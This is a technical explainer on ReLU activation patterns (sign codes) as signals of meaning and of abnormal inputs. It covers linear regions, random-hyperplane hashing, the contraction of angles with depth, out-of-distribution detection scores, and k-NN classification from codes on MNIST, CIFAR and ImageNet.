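# On/off neuron patterns as signals of meaning and of abnormal inputs

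## What an activation pattern is

An artificial neural network computes its output through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the products and a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation. In a network with rectified linear units (ReLU), the neuron outputs its pre-activation if that is positive and zero otherwise, so relu(h) = max(0, h). A neuron is on if its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. An input's activation pattern, or code, is the string of bits with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. The pattern may cover one layer or the whole network.

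Researchers have used activation patterns to identify an image's class, group images by concept, flag inputs that are unfamiliar or have been tampered with, detect toxic text from inside language models, and track how training changes a network. Getting a pattern takes almost no extra computation, since any run of the network produces one, and the pattern has an exact geometric meaning. It is less clear what the pattern adds to the numbers it is computed from.

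### Three neurons in the plane

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and one layer of three neurons with these pre-activations:

h1 = x1 − x2

h2 = x1 + x2 − 1

h3 = x2 − 0.8

At the point (2, 1) the pre-activations are 1, 2 and 0.2. All are positive, so the code is 111. At (1, 2) they are −1, 2 and 1.2, so the code is 011. At (0.2, 0.1) they are 0.1, −0.7 and −0.7, so the code is 100.

The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions in which they differ. It is 1 between 111 and 011, 2 between 111 and 100, and 3 between 011 and 100. Each neuron's pre-activation is zero along a straight line that separates the inputs where the neuron is on from those where it is off. Chaudhari and Moura (2026) point out in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* that, for a single layer, the Hamming distance therefore counts the boundaries that a straight segment between the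 two inputs crosses. The segment from (1, 2) to (0.2, 0.1) crosses the boundaries of the third, second and first neurons in that order, so the code changes from 011 to 010, then to 000, and then to 100.

Three bits allow eight strings, but 101 never occurs, which leaves seven. That string would need x1 > x2 and x2 > 0.8, so x1 + x2 would exceed 1.6, which makes h2 positive and forces the middle bit to 1. A classical formula gives the same count. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet in a point, three lines cut the plane into 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 pieces. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) applies this formula to networks with one hidden layer.

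The gap between possible and actual codes widens quickly as networks grow. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) trained a network with 22 hidden neurons on 20,000 points in the plane. If the neurons switched on and off independently, more than four million codes would be possible, but the points produced 266. The formula gives a similar number, 254, for 22 neurons in a single layer.

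### Why one pattern fixes one affine map

Let the output of the small network be f = relu(h1) + 2 relu(h2) − relu(h3). Wherever the code is 111, each relu returns its argument unchanged, so

f = (x1 − x2) + 2(x1 + x2 − 1) − (x2 − 0.8) = 3x1 − 1.2.

This is an affine map, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. At (2, 1) it gives 4.8, which matches the sum computed directly from the neurons, 1 + 4 − 0.2. Where the code is 011, the first neuron contributes nothing, so f = 2x1 + x2 − 1.2. The seven codes and their maps are as follows.

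| Code | A point with this code | Output f on the region | Value at the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | (2, 1) | 3x1 − 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 011 | (1, 2) | 2x1 + x2 − 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 110 | (2, 0.5) | 3x1 + x2 − 2 | 4.5 |
| 100 | (0.2, 0.1) | x1 − x2 | 0.1 |
| 010 | (0.5, 0.7) | 2x1 + 2x2 − 2 | 0.4 |
| 001 | (0, 0.9) | 0.8 − x2 | −0.1 |
| 000 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0 | 0 |

The argument holds at any depth, and Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give it layer by layer. In the first layer every pre-activation is an affine function of the input. Now fix the states. A neuron that is on outputs its pre-activation, and a neuron that is off outputs zero, so both outputs are affine in the input. The second layer takes weighted sums of these outputs, which are affine again, and the same step repeats up to the last layer. For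 two hidden layers with weight matrices A1, A2, A3 and biases b1, b2, b3, the network computes

f(x) = A3 D2 (A2 D1 (A1 x + b1) + b2) + b3,

where D1 and D2 are diagonal matrices with the code's bits on the diagonal. Once the code is fixed, everything here except x is constant.

The region of inputs that share a code is a convex polyhedron. A neuron is on when its pre-activation is positive and off when it is zero or less. With every neuron's state fixed, each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the input, which holds on one side of a flat boundary. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) counts one such inequality for each hidden neuron. Because the region is convex, if two inputs share a code, so does every point on the segment between them.

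After the first layer, a neuron's boundary can bend. For example, we can add a second layer with one neuron whose pre-activation is h4 = f − 3. Inside region 111, its boundary is the vertical line x1 = 1.4. Across the diagonal, in region 011, the boundary becomes 2x1 + x2 = 4.2, which slopes up and to the left. The two pieces meet at (1.4, 1.4). Hanin and Rolnick call such boundaries "bent hyperplanes" and show that they can bend only where they meet the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. A straight segment can cross a bent boundary twice, flipping the neuron's bit and then flipping it back, so in deep networks the Hamming distance can be smaller than the number of crossings.

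The set of inputs that share one code is called a linear region, or polytope, though usage varies. Hanin and Rolnick call this set an activation region and keep "linear region" for a connected piece of input space where the function's slope does not change. Inputs in such a piece can have different codes, for example when a whole layer is off and the states of earlier neurons no longer affect the output. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature. One network with six hidden neurons has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions, depending on the definition. In the three-neuron example, no two regions have the same map, so Hanin and Rolnick's two terms describe the same sets.

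### What the bits keep and what they discard

*The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each neuron's output into a sign and a magnitude. The signs identify the region an input lies in, and the magnitudes give its position inside that region. Binarising keeps only the signs.

The points (2, 1) and (20, 10) both have code 111, yet the network outputs 4.8 for the first and 58.8 for the second. The code can also change when the output barely does. The point (2, 0.7) is only 0.3 away from (2, 1) and its output is 4.7, but its code is 110. In a ReLU network, a 1 omits the neuron's value, which the next layer depends on, whereas a 0 omits only how far the neuron was below zero, which ReLU doesn't pass to the next layer.

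An activation pattern does not record how far the input is from the nearest boundary. For a first-layer neuron, the distance to its boundary is |h| divided by the length of its weight vector. At (2, 1), the first neuron has |h1| = 1 and weights (1, −1) of length √2, so its boundary is about 0.71 away. The second neuron's boundary is 2/√2, or about 1.41, away. The third neuron has |h3| = 0.2 and weights (0, 1) of length 1, so its boundary is the nearest, 0.2 straight down. For neurons in deeper layers, the gradient of the pre-activation with respect to the input replaces the weight vector in the formula. The smallest result over all neurons is the exact distance to the edge of the region.

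### Names for the same object

Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, call the pattern a "submask" because it marks the subnetwork that is active for an input. Chu and colleagues call it a "configuration" and allow more than two states per neuron, to cover other piecewise linear activations. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, call it a "neural code" and arrange the bits in a matrix with one row per layer.

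Jamil, King and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, call an activation pattern a "bit vector". They read the bits from all 17 ReLU layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier whose first ReLU layer alone has 802,816 neurons. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, use the term "spline code" and define it for any run of consecutive layers. If the run starts in the middle of the network, the code labels a region in the space of inputs to the run's first layer rather than in the space of images.

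Chaudhari and Moura call this pattern an "activation code", and Göring and colleagues call it a "sign code". The second term also covers smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU. With these, the sign still shows which side of a neuron's boundary the input is on, but the map inside a region is no longer affine. In the gated MLP layers common in language models, the nearest equivalent of the on/off state is the sign of the gate's pre-activation.

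### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The full code only identifies a linear region. He et al. found that in large trained networks, almost every region contained at most one training example. They measure this with a redundancy ratio, (n − m)/n, where n examples fall in m regions. The points (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0.2, 0.1) lie in three different regions, so their ratio is 0. Adding (20, 10), which shares a region with (2, 1), raises it to 1/4. With a ratio near zero on real data, few examples share a code, so any method that uses codes to recognise a class has to look for similar codes rather than identical ones.

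Similarity between codes usually means a small Hamming distance. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) treats two inputs as close if they switch on almost the same set of ReLU units. Jamil and colleagues use the Hamming distance because finding the true number of steps from one region to another takes too much computation. Neighbouring regions differ in exactly one bit, so the distance is a lower bound on that number. Similarity can also be measured by overlap, the number of neurons that are on for both inputs. An identity in Chaudhari and Moura gives the overlap as half the difference between the total number of active neurons in the two codes and their Hamming distance. The pair 111 and 011 and the pair 100 and 000 both have distance 1, but their overlaps are (3 + 2 − 1)/2 = 2 and (1 + 0 − 1)/2 = 0. Methods based on overlap can therefore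 rank pairs differently from methods based on distance.

A summary reduces the code to one or a few numbers, most simply the share of neurons that are on. This share is 100% for 111 and 33% for 100, 010 and 001, even though any two of the last three codes differ in two of their three bits. If a detector works using only such a summary, that is evidence that the number of active neurons matters, but it doesn't show whether it matters which neurons are active.

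The number of regions near an input depends on where the surrounding boundaries run, so the input's code alone does not determine it. A disc of radius 0.35 meets two regions when centered on (2, 1) and all seven when centered on (0.5, 0.7). Such counts are an imperfect measure of how strongly the function bends around an input, although researchers often use them as one. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis of trained networks in which many linear regions had nearly the same affine map as others nearby, so the count overstated the nonlinearity.

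### Probes and detection scores

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal values to predict some property of the input. In the three-neuron network, a probe that reads only the first bit predicts without error whether x1 exceeds x2. High accuracy may reflect the probe more than the network, however. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word type a random label and trained the same probe on these labels, which it can learn only by memorising. One probe reached 97.3% accuracy at naming parts of speech, but it also reached 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe did almost as well on parts of speech, at 97.2%, but reached only 71.2% on the random labels, so its accuracy on the real task is much better evidence about the representation.

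A probe may also succeed on a property that the network does not need. In synthetic tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) recovered properties from representations with high accuracy even when the training task did not require them. A probe's failure is also weak evidence. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable where the researcher looked.

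Detectors give each input a score and have their own evaluation measures. An out-of-distribution input is one from a different source than the training data, such as an animal of a species the network never saw. Suppose a detector stores the codes of the training inputs and scores a new input by its Hamming distance to the nearest stored code. Of twenty normal test inputs, ten score 0, six score 1, three score 2 and one scores 4. Five out-of-distribution inputs score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6.

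AUROC is the probability that a random out-of-distribution input scores above a random normal one, with ties counting half. The 5 out-of-distribution and 20 normal inputs form 100 pairs. The out-of-distribution input whose score is 1 ranks above ten normal inputs and ties with six, so it contributes 10 + 6/2 = 13. The other four contribute 17.5, 19, 20 and 20. These sum to 89.5, giving an AUROC of 89.5%. Chance would give 50% and perfect separation 100%.

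FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. Accepting every score up to 2 lets through 19 of the 20 normal inputs and two of the five out-of-distribution inputs, so the FPR95 is 40%. A detector with an AUROC near 90% can therefore still miss 40% of out-of-distribution inputs at a usable threshold.

The direction of the measure varies between papers, so readers need to check it. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) treats out-of-distribution inputs as the positive cases, while *In or Out?* (2023) gives higher scores to normal inputs. AUROC stays the same if the score is reversed along with the positive class, but FPR95 does not. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *In or Out?* use the definition above. *MorphSNN* (2026) instead sets the threshold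 to catch 95% of out-of-distribution inputs and reports the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged. In the example, the detector would have to flag every score of 1 or more to catch all five out-of-distribution inputs, so FPR95 would be 50% instead of 40%.

### Meaning or inherited similarity

A layer computes its code from its input, so the code can rearrange the input's information but cannot add to it. In the example, a linear classifier could read the first bit just as well from x1 and x2. The code 010, however, marks a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0.5), (0.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.8), which no single straight line can separate from everything around it. A linear probe on the bits can, because the second bit minus the first and the third equals 1 for 010 and 0 or less for every other code. Lines drawn at random would also enclose some shapes in this way, so an untrained network is a necessary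 comparison.

A network's codes reflect the input to some extent even before training. Chaudhari and Moura show that in a layer with random weights and biases, the expected share of bits that differ between two inputs' codes is proportional to the angle between the inputs, once a constant coordinate is added to each to account for the bias. Such a layer is a random-hyperplane hash. So if images of the same class have similar pixel values, their codes will agree more than chance before any training. Srivastava and colleagues found that codes for handwritten digits formed ten clear clusters, one per digit, in the second-to-last layer of a trained network. Before training, they saw no structure in that layer but some in the first.

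That contrast suggests that training has an effect, but it does not show that the effect is in the bits themselves. A late layer's input comes from earlier layers that have already learned to separate the classes, so even a random code of that input would show clusters. The same doubt applies to the finding of Göring and colleagues that a nearest-neighbour classifier using only the last layer's signs matches the accuracy of large networks on small image benchmarks. This match shows that the signs are sufficient to recover the class, but not how much the earlier layers had already separated the classes. The evidence must distinguish between a code that carries meaning of its own and one that only reflects similarity already present in the layer's input.

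## What sign patterns preserve even when the weights are random

A layer with random weights has not been trained, so any class structure in its codes must come from its inputs. This makes random layers a useful baseline for trained ones. A theorem about random hyperplanes gives the baseline exactly for a single layer, and a related formula extends it to deep networks.

### One random neuron and two inputs

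Suppose two input vectors x and y have an angle θ between them, and a neuron has no bias and independent Gaussian weights. The neuron's boundary is the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to its weight vector. The bits of x and y differ exactly when this hyperplane passes between them.

Only the part of the weight vector that lies in the plane of x and y affects the two signs, because the rest is perpendicular to both. A Gaussian vector has no preferred direction, so this part is equally likely to point any way in the plane. The hyperplane meets the plane in a line through the origin, so this line is also equally likely to have any direction. The bits differ when the line passes between x and y, which happens for θ of the 180 degrees it can turn through before it repeats. The probability of this is θ/180, or θ/π with θ in radians, and does not depend on the lengths of x and y or on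 the number of input dimensions.

Goemans and Williamson (1995), in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*, proved this for the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the largest total weight. Their algorithm gives each vertex a vector and splits the vectors with a random hyperplane. Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, used random hyperplanes to compress data. Each hyperplane supplies one bit, and the share of matching bits in two codes estimates 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the original vectors. This is a locality-sensitive hash, a function that gives similar objects the same value more often than dissimilar ones. A computer can use it to find similar objects by comparing short codes instead of the original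 vectors.

### A thousand neurons

A random layer with 1,000 independent neurons is equivalent to running this experiment 1,000 times. The Hamming distance between two codes follows a binomial distribution with mean 1,000p and standard deviation √(1,000p(1 − p)), where p = θ/π. For inputs 60 degrees apart, p is 1/3, so about 333 bits differ, with a standard deviation of 15. For inputs 30 degrees apart, p is 1/6, so about 167 bits differ, with a standard deviation of 12.

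Multiplying the share of differing bits by 180 gives an estimate of the angle in degrees. With 1,000 neurons, the standard error is 2.7 degrees at a true angle of 60 degrees and 2.1 degrees at 30. Four times as many neurons would halve these errors. With ten neurons, the expected distance is 3.3 bits at 60 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 1.7 bits at 30 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the two distributions overlap heavily.

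If images of the same class were always 30 degrees apart and images of different classes 60 degrees apart, the expected distances with 1,000 neurons would differ by more than ten standard deviations. A nearest-neighbour classifier using these codes would make almost no mistakes, even though no neuron had learned anything about the classes.

### Every pair at once

A classifier compares many pairs of inputs using the same neurons, and by chance the estimated angle between some pairs could be badly wrong. Plan and Vershynin (2011) prove in *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations* that with enough random hyperplanes, the share of differing bits is close to θ/π for all pairs in a set at once, where θ is the angle between the two inputs. For a finite set, the number of hyperplanes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard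 bound on the error of an average, about 3,700 hyperplanes are enough for 1,000 inputs, and about 6,450 for a million, to keep the share of differing bits within 5 percentage points of θ/π for every pair with 99% probability. This corresponds to an error of at most 9 degrees in the angle.

For infinite sets, the number of hyperplanes needed depends on the set's effective dimension, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. For example, if the inputs have n coordinates but only s are nonzero, the number of hyperplanes grows with s log(n/s) rather than n. A layer can therefore preserve the angles with far fewer neurons than input coordinates.

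Plan and Vershynin also show that inputs that share a code must have a small angle between them. Enough random hyperplanes will therefore give almost every input its own code, provided the inputs are not too similar. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein, 2015) applies these results to neural networks and concludes that the signs of one random ReLU layer approximately preserve the angles between its inputs.

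### Why the differences fade with depth

The result for one layer cannot simply be repeated, because the next layer receives the ReLU outputs rather than the code. We therefore need the angle θ' between the outputs for x and y. Let x and y have length 1, and let w be the weight vector of a random neuron, with entries of variance 1. The neuron's two outputs have a nonzero product only if it is on for both inputs, which happens when w points into a wedge of π − θ radians. Averaging the product over all directions and lengths of w gives

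E[relu(w·x) relu(w·y)] = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / 2π.

For a single input, the average squared output is 1/2, since ReLU removes half of the pre-activations. In a wide layer, dividing the first average by the second gives the cosine of the output angle:

cos θ' = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

At 60 degrees, the formula gives a cosine of (0.866 + 2.094 × 0.5)/3.142 = 0.609, so the output angle is about 52.5 degrees. The formula comes from the arc-cosine kernel, which describes the similarity of two inputs after a wide random ReLU layer. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) extends this analysis from Gaussian weights to more general distributions. Giryes and colleagues prove an equivalent formula with a bound on the error.

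The angle shrinks because ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Two vectors without negative entries can be at most 90 degrees apart, so even opposite inputs end up 90 degrees apart. Inputs that start 90 degrees apart end up 71.4 degrees apart. Each later layer shrinks the angle again, so the codes become more similar. The table gives the expected number of differing bits per 1,000 neurons in an untrained network with wide layers and no biases.

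| Angle between the network's inputs | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 500 | 397 | 237 | 163 |
| 60° | 333 | 292 | 199 | 145 |
| 30° | 167 | 157 | 128 | 104 |

The pairs stay in the same order at every depth, but the differences between their distances shrink. The gap between the 60-degree and 30-degree pairs falls from 167 bits in the first layer to 41 in the eleventh, while the standard deviation for the 60-degree pair only falls from 15 to 11. When the angle θ between two inputs is small, each layer reduces it by about θ²/(3π) radians, so after many layers the angle is close to 3π divided by the number of layers, regardless of the starting angle. After 100 layers, both angles are below 5 degrees. The expected distances then differ by less than two bits, with a standard deviation of about five, so a 1,000-bit code barely distinguishes the pairs.

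This contraction only partly explains why Srivastava and colleagues found some structure in the codes from the first layer of an untrained network but none in those from the last hidden layer. The network had only three hidden layers, and by the formula, inputs 60 degrees apart would still differ in about 260 of every 1,000 bits in the third layer, and inputs 30 degrees apart in about 148. They judged the structure from a two-dimensional plot, which may hide differences that a classifier could use.

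### What training changes

Giryes and colleagues also tested the formula on a trained 19-layer image classifier. For 30,000 pairs of images, they measured the angle between the two images at the input, after eight layers and after sixteen. For input angles up to 45 degrees, they approximated the formula as a 5% reduction per layer, which would leave 66% of the angle after eight layers and 44% after sixteen. The measured ratios were centred close to these values. The approximation is rough, since the exact formula leaves 51% of a 30-degree angle and 41% of a 45-degree angle after sixteen layers. Even so, the trained network reduced the angle between typical images about as much as a random one would.

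Trained and random networks differed near the boundaries between classes. Giryes and colleagues used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They measured the distance from each image to the farthest image of its own class and to the nearest image of another class. The trained networks reduced the largest distances within a class more than random networks did, and moved the nearest images of different classes further apart. Distances between randomly chosen pairs changed only slightly. These measurements used real-valued outputs rather than codes, but they suggest that an average over all pairs can miss much of what a network has learned.

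Giryes and colleagues originally claimed that even random layers help separate classes. According to one of their theorems, a random ReLU layer shrinks the Euclidean distance between two inputs more when the angle between them is small. If images of the same class tend to have small angles between them, the layer would pull each class together relative to the others.

Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, found a sign error in that theorem. For inputs of length 1, the correct expected squared distance after the layer is

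½|x − y|² − (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π,

whereas the original formula added the last term. At 60 degrees, the layer keeps 39% of the squared distance, and at 30 degrees it keeps 44%. The larger angle therefore loses more, which is the opposite of the original claim. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2020), in *Correction*, accepted that the formula was wrong but argued that the mistake affected only one claim in their paper. The theorems about angles and about the signs of a single layer remain valid.

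Even with the original sign, a random layer could not have used class membership. Giryes and colleagues note that such a layer distorts two pairs of images separated by the same angle about equally, whether or not the images in each pair belong to the same class.

### The deflationary reading

These results support the view that codes cluster by class because the layer's inputs already do, with the neurons acting as hash functions. On this view, if two inputs reach a layer of m neurons as vectors separated by an angle θ, their codes differ in about mθ/π positions. Classes would affect the codes only through these angles, so other weights of the same general kind would cluster the codes by class equally well.

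Under this reading, earlier layers may still have learned a great deal. The codes would still be useful for search or for detecting unusual inputs, but they would not show that the pattern of active neurons has a meaning of its own. In the first hidden layer, u and v are the images themselves, so the codes would reflect little more than pixel-level similarity between images.

He and colleagues claim that trained networks behave as hash encoders. Their evidence is that almost every training example has its own code and that simple classifiers can recover the classes from the codes. Random hyperplanes would also produce both effects if there were enough of them and the layer's inputs already clustered by class.

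Another result from the same paper is harder to explain this way. He and colleagues report that both properties became stronger with longer training, in experiments that included networks with a single hidden layer. That layer's inputs are pixels, which do not change during training, so any improvement in its codes must come from changes to its own weights and biases.

### Where the assumptions fail

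The theorem assumes that weight vectors are independent and point in random directions, and training can break both assumptions. Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons consists of 100 groups of ten identical neurons. For inputs 60 degrees apart, the expected distance is still 333 bits, but the standard deviation rises from 15 to 47. This kind of dependence makes the code a noisier estimate of the angle but doesn't favour any class.

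A preference for certain directions matters more. If training places many boundaries between two classes, two inputs from different classes could differ in 500 bits at an angle of only 30 degrees, while two inputs from the same class differ in 50 bits at 60 degrees. With a random hash, the second pair would differ in more bits than the first. Such a reversal would be strong evidence that the layer's weights carry information about the classes.

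The distribution of the weights can matter even without training. Suppose every weight is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) are 26.6 degrees apart, so about 15% of Gaussian hyperplanes would separate them. With weights of ±1, a neuron without a bias never separates them, because the second coordinate is too small to reverse the sign set by the first. *Non-Gaussian Hyperplane Tessellations and Robust One-Bit Compressed Sensing* (2018) examines when non-Gaussian distributions can preserve distances, including for inputs of different lengths.

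Biases make the code sensitive to length as well as direction. The points (2, 1) and (20, 10) lie in the same direction, so no hyperplane through the origin can separate them. If each neuron has a random bias from the same distribution as its weights, the bias acts as a weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1. The points become (2, 1, 1) and (20, 10, 1), which are 21.5 degrees apart, so about 12% of the bits differ. Plan and Vershynin use a similar extra dimension to show that, for a bounded set, suitable hyperplanes with offsets can make the share of differing bits nearly proportional to Euclidean distance.

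In a trained network, biases and dependent weights can change the codes drastically. He and colleagues gave random inputs from a ball around the origin to small networks trained on handwritten digits. The redundancy ratio was above 0.8, so most of these inputs shared a code with another. Random directions in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel, are nearly at right angles, so with 50 independent random hyperplanes through the origin, two such inputs would differ in about 25 bits and almost never share a code. The trained layers therefore did not hash these inputs as random hyperplanes would. He and colleagues suggest that training shrinks the regions near the data but leaves distant ones largely unchanged.

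He and colleagues cite earlier work that found that many ReLU neurons in a trained network are always on or always off across the training set. These neurons add nothing to the Hamming distance between training examples. If 600 of 1,000 neurons are constant and the other 400 behave like random hyperplanes, inputs 60 degrees apart differ in about 133 bits instead of 333.

Sparsity, meaning that few neurons are on for any one input, also distorts Hamming distance. Suppose two codes of 1,000 bits each have 50 active neurons in unrelated positions. The expected overlap is 2.5 neurons, so the codes differ in about 95 bits. With 300 active neurons each, the expected overlap is 90 neurons, and they differ in about 420 bits. The sparse codes look much more similar, although neither pair overlaps more than chance predicts. A difference in the number of active neurons can therefore be mistaken for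 a difference in meaning.

### Controls that separate the readings

An untrained network of the same shape shows how much class structure comes from the images and the architecture. Researchers should initialise it the same way as the trained network, including its biases, and average over several random seeds. If its on/off codes identify classes as well as the trained network's do, the trained codes give no evidence of learning. If the trained codes do better, the improvement could come from learning in the layer under study or in any earlier layer.

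To isolate a layer's contribution, researchers can keep the trained network up to that layer and replace the layer's weights with random ones. The number of neurons must stay the same, since longer codes estimate angles more accurately. If the random codes identify the classes just as well as the trained ones, random weights are enough to explain the layer's success. If the trained codes do better, the layer's learned weights or biases contributed. For the first hidden layer, this control is the same as using an untrained network, because both apply random weights to pixels.

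This comparison must also account for biases. The outputs of an earlier ReLU layer have no negative entries and may all point in similar directions, so many hyperplanes through the origin could have all of them on the same side. A random layer might then do badly only because few of its neurons switch between on and off across inputs. One remedy is to pair each random neuron with a trained one and adjust the random neuron's bias until both are on for the same share of inputs. Running the experiment with and without this adjustment would show how much of the difference comes from the boundaries' positions and how much from their directions.

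Srivastava and colleagues compared their codes with DiffHash, a hashing method designed for retrieval that learns from pairs of examples labelled as similar or dissimilar. Both methods used the same network's features, but the comparison does not show how well random hyperplanes would have done on them.

Comparing the codes with the layer's real-valued activations shows how much information is lost by keeping only the signs. Srivastava and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10, using networks whose codes record which unit in each group had the largest value. A nearest-neighbour classifier misclassified 9.63% of images using activations and 11.36% using codes, so the codes kept most of the information it needed. A random hash can also preserve most of this information, so a small loss does not rule out the deflationary reading. If a simple classifier did better with codes than with activations,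 that would show only that the binary form was easier for it to use.

The last control matches codes by the number of active neurons. Researchers can compare only inputs with similar counts, or replace each code with a random one that has the same number of ones. The random replacement removes all information about which neurons were on, so a classifier or detector that works equally well afterward was relying on the count. For example, a handwritten 1 usually has less ink than an 8, so the count alone might separate these digits in a layer with biases.

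## Recovering an image's class from its pattern

A direct way to test whether codes carry class information is to classify images by their codes alone. Researchers train a network on labelled images and record each training image's code in one layer. They give a new image the most common label among the k training images with the closest codes. This k-nearest-neighbour method (k-NN) does not use the neurons' values or the network's own prediction.

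### Handwritten digits

Srivastava and colleagues applied k-NN to codes from the last hidden layer of networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With a ReLU network, k-NN misclassified 158 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 161 for the network itself. Results varied slightly between training runs, so a difference of three images means little.

They also plotted the 1,000-bit codes with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional data in the plane so that close neighbours stay close. The plot had one cluster per digit, but some images lay in the cluster of the digit the network predicted instead of their true digit. For instance, some 4s that the network mistook for 9s lay among the 9s.

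Srivastava and colleagues also tested two kinds of network whose neurons compete in small groups. The code marks the neuron with the largest value in each group. In a local winner-take-all network, the next layer receives the winner's value and zeros from the rest of the group. In a maxout network, it receives only the largest value, regardless of which neuron produced it. With codes from the winner-take-all network, k-NN made 154 errors, while the network itself made 142. With codes from the maxout network, k-NN made 131 errors, while the network itself made 116.

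The maxout result shows that a code can predict the class even when the network does not use the code. If two images produce the same largest values but have different winners, their codes differ, yet the output layer produces the same output for both.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ReLU networks with and without dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training to reduce overfitting. When the two versions had similar validation error, k-NN was about equally accurate on their codes. As dropout training continued and validation error fell further, k-NN accuracy on the codes improved too. The codes changed most during the first few passes through the training data, when the average neuron changed state for up to 20% of images between one pass and the next, but this soon fell below 5%.

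### What the gaps say about magnitude

On harder datasets, k-NN does worse with codes than with real-valued activations. Srivastava and colleagues measured this with maxout networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small colour photographs. The table gives error rates averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Network's own output | k-NN on activations | k-NN on pre-activations | k-NN on codes |
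|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.94% | 9.63% | 10.11% | 11.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.49% | 37.54% | 41.37% | 43.63% |

Replacing activations with codes adds 1.73 percentage points of error on CIFAR-10 and 6.09 on CIFAR-100. These gaps may not reflect only the class information that the magnitudes held, because k-NN also depends on how well distances between the vectors match differences between the classes. On CIFAR-100, k-NN did 3.83 points worse with pre-activations than with activations. This loss must come from the distances, since pre-activations determine both the largest value in each group and which neuron had it, and so contain everything in the other two representations.

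Comparing codes with pre-activations is fairer because both have one entry per neuron. The codes score 1.25 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 2.26 points lower on CIFAR-100, so converting values to bits accounts for less than half of the 6.09-point gap on CIFAR-100.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested codes on ImageNet, using more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each photograph had a 4,096-bit code, and the codes for the whole training set took about 0.5 GB. For each validation image, they found the 100 training images with the closest codes, weighted them by inverse distance, and returned the five classes with the highest totals. The correct class was missing from these five for 29.2% of images, compared with 19.2% for the network itself. With a more accurate network, the error rates were 20.4% and 13.5%, a gap of about 7 points instead of 10.

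The retrieval test ranked training images by the similarity of their codes and measured mean average precision, which is higher when images of the right class come first. The codes scored 58.3 for the top five results and 46.7 for the top 100, while DiffHash, the hashing method trained on labelled pairs, scored 61.0 and 49.5. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the small difference to the network's features, which already separated the classes well. If so, the scores depend more on the features than on how they are turned into bits.

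### When magnitudes matter less

On CIFAR-10, Göring and colleagues found that the gap between k-NN on last-layer signs and the full network fell below three percentage points once the network was both wide and deep enough. Narrow or shallow networks had larger gaps. They found similar agreement across 540 trained networks, including transformers and networks with smooth activation functions. Width alone does not guarantee a small gap. In a smaller test on photographs of house numbers, a network with eight layers of 256 neurons had a gap of 0.8 points. With 1,024 neurons per layer, the gap was 4.6 points, and adding two layers to this wider network reduced it to 0.4.

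To explain the pattern, Göring and colleagues split the network's output into two parts. The first is the output they get by replacing each last-layer neuron's magnitude with its average over all inputs that give the neuron the same sign, so it depends only on the code. The second is the error from ignoring the actual magnitudes. Suppose each neuron's bit adds 0.1 on average to the predicted class's lead, and ignoring its magnitude adds an independent error with standard deviation 1. With 100 neurons, the average lead is 10 and the error's standard deviation is also 10. With 10,000 neurons, the lead grows to 1,000 but the standard deviation only to 100, so the error rarely changes the answer.

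This works only if the bits favour the predicted class, which seems to require depth. On the house numbers, the bits-only version of a network with one hidden layer agreed with the full network on fewer than 35% of test images, even with 1,024 neurons. With six layers of at least 64 neurons each, agreement exceeded 90%. So in shallow networks, much of the information the output layer uses is in the magnitudes.

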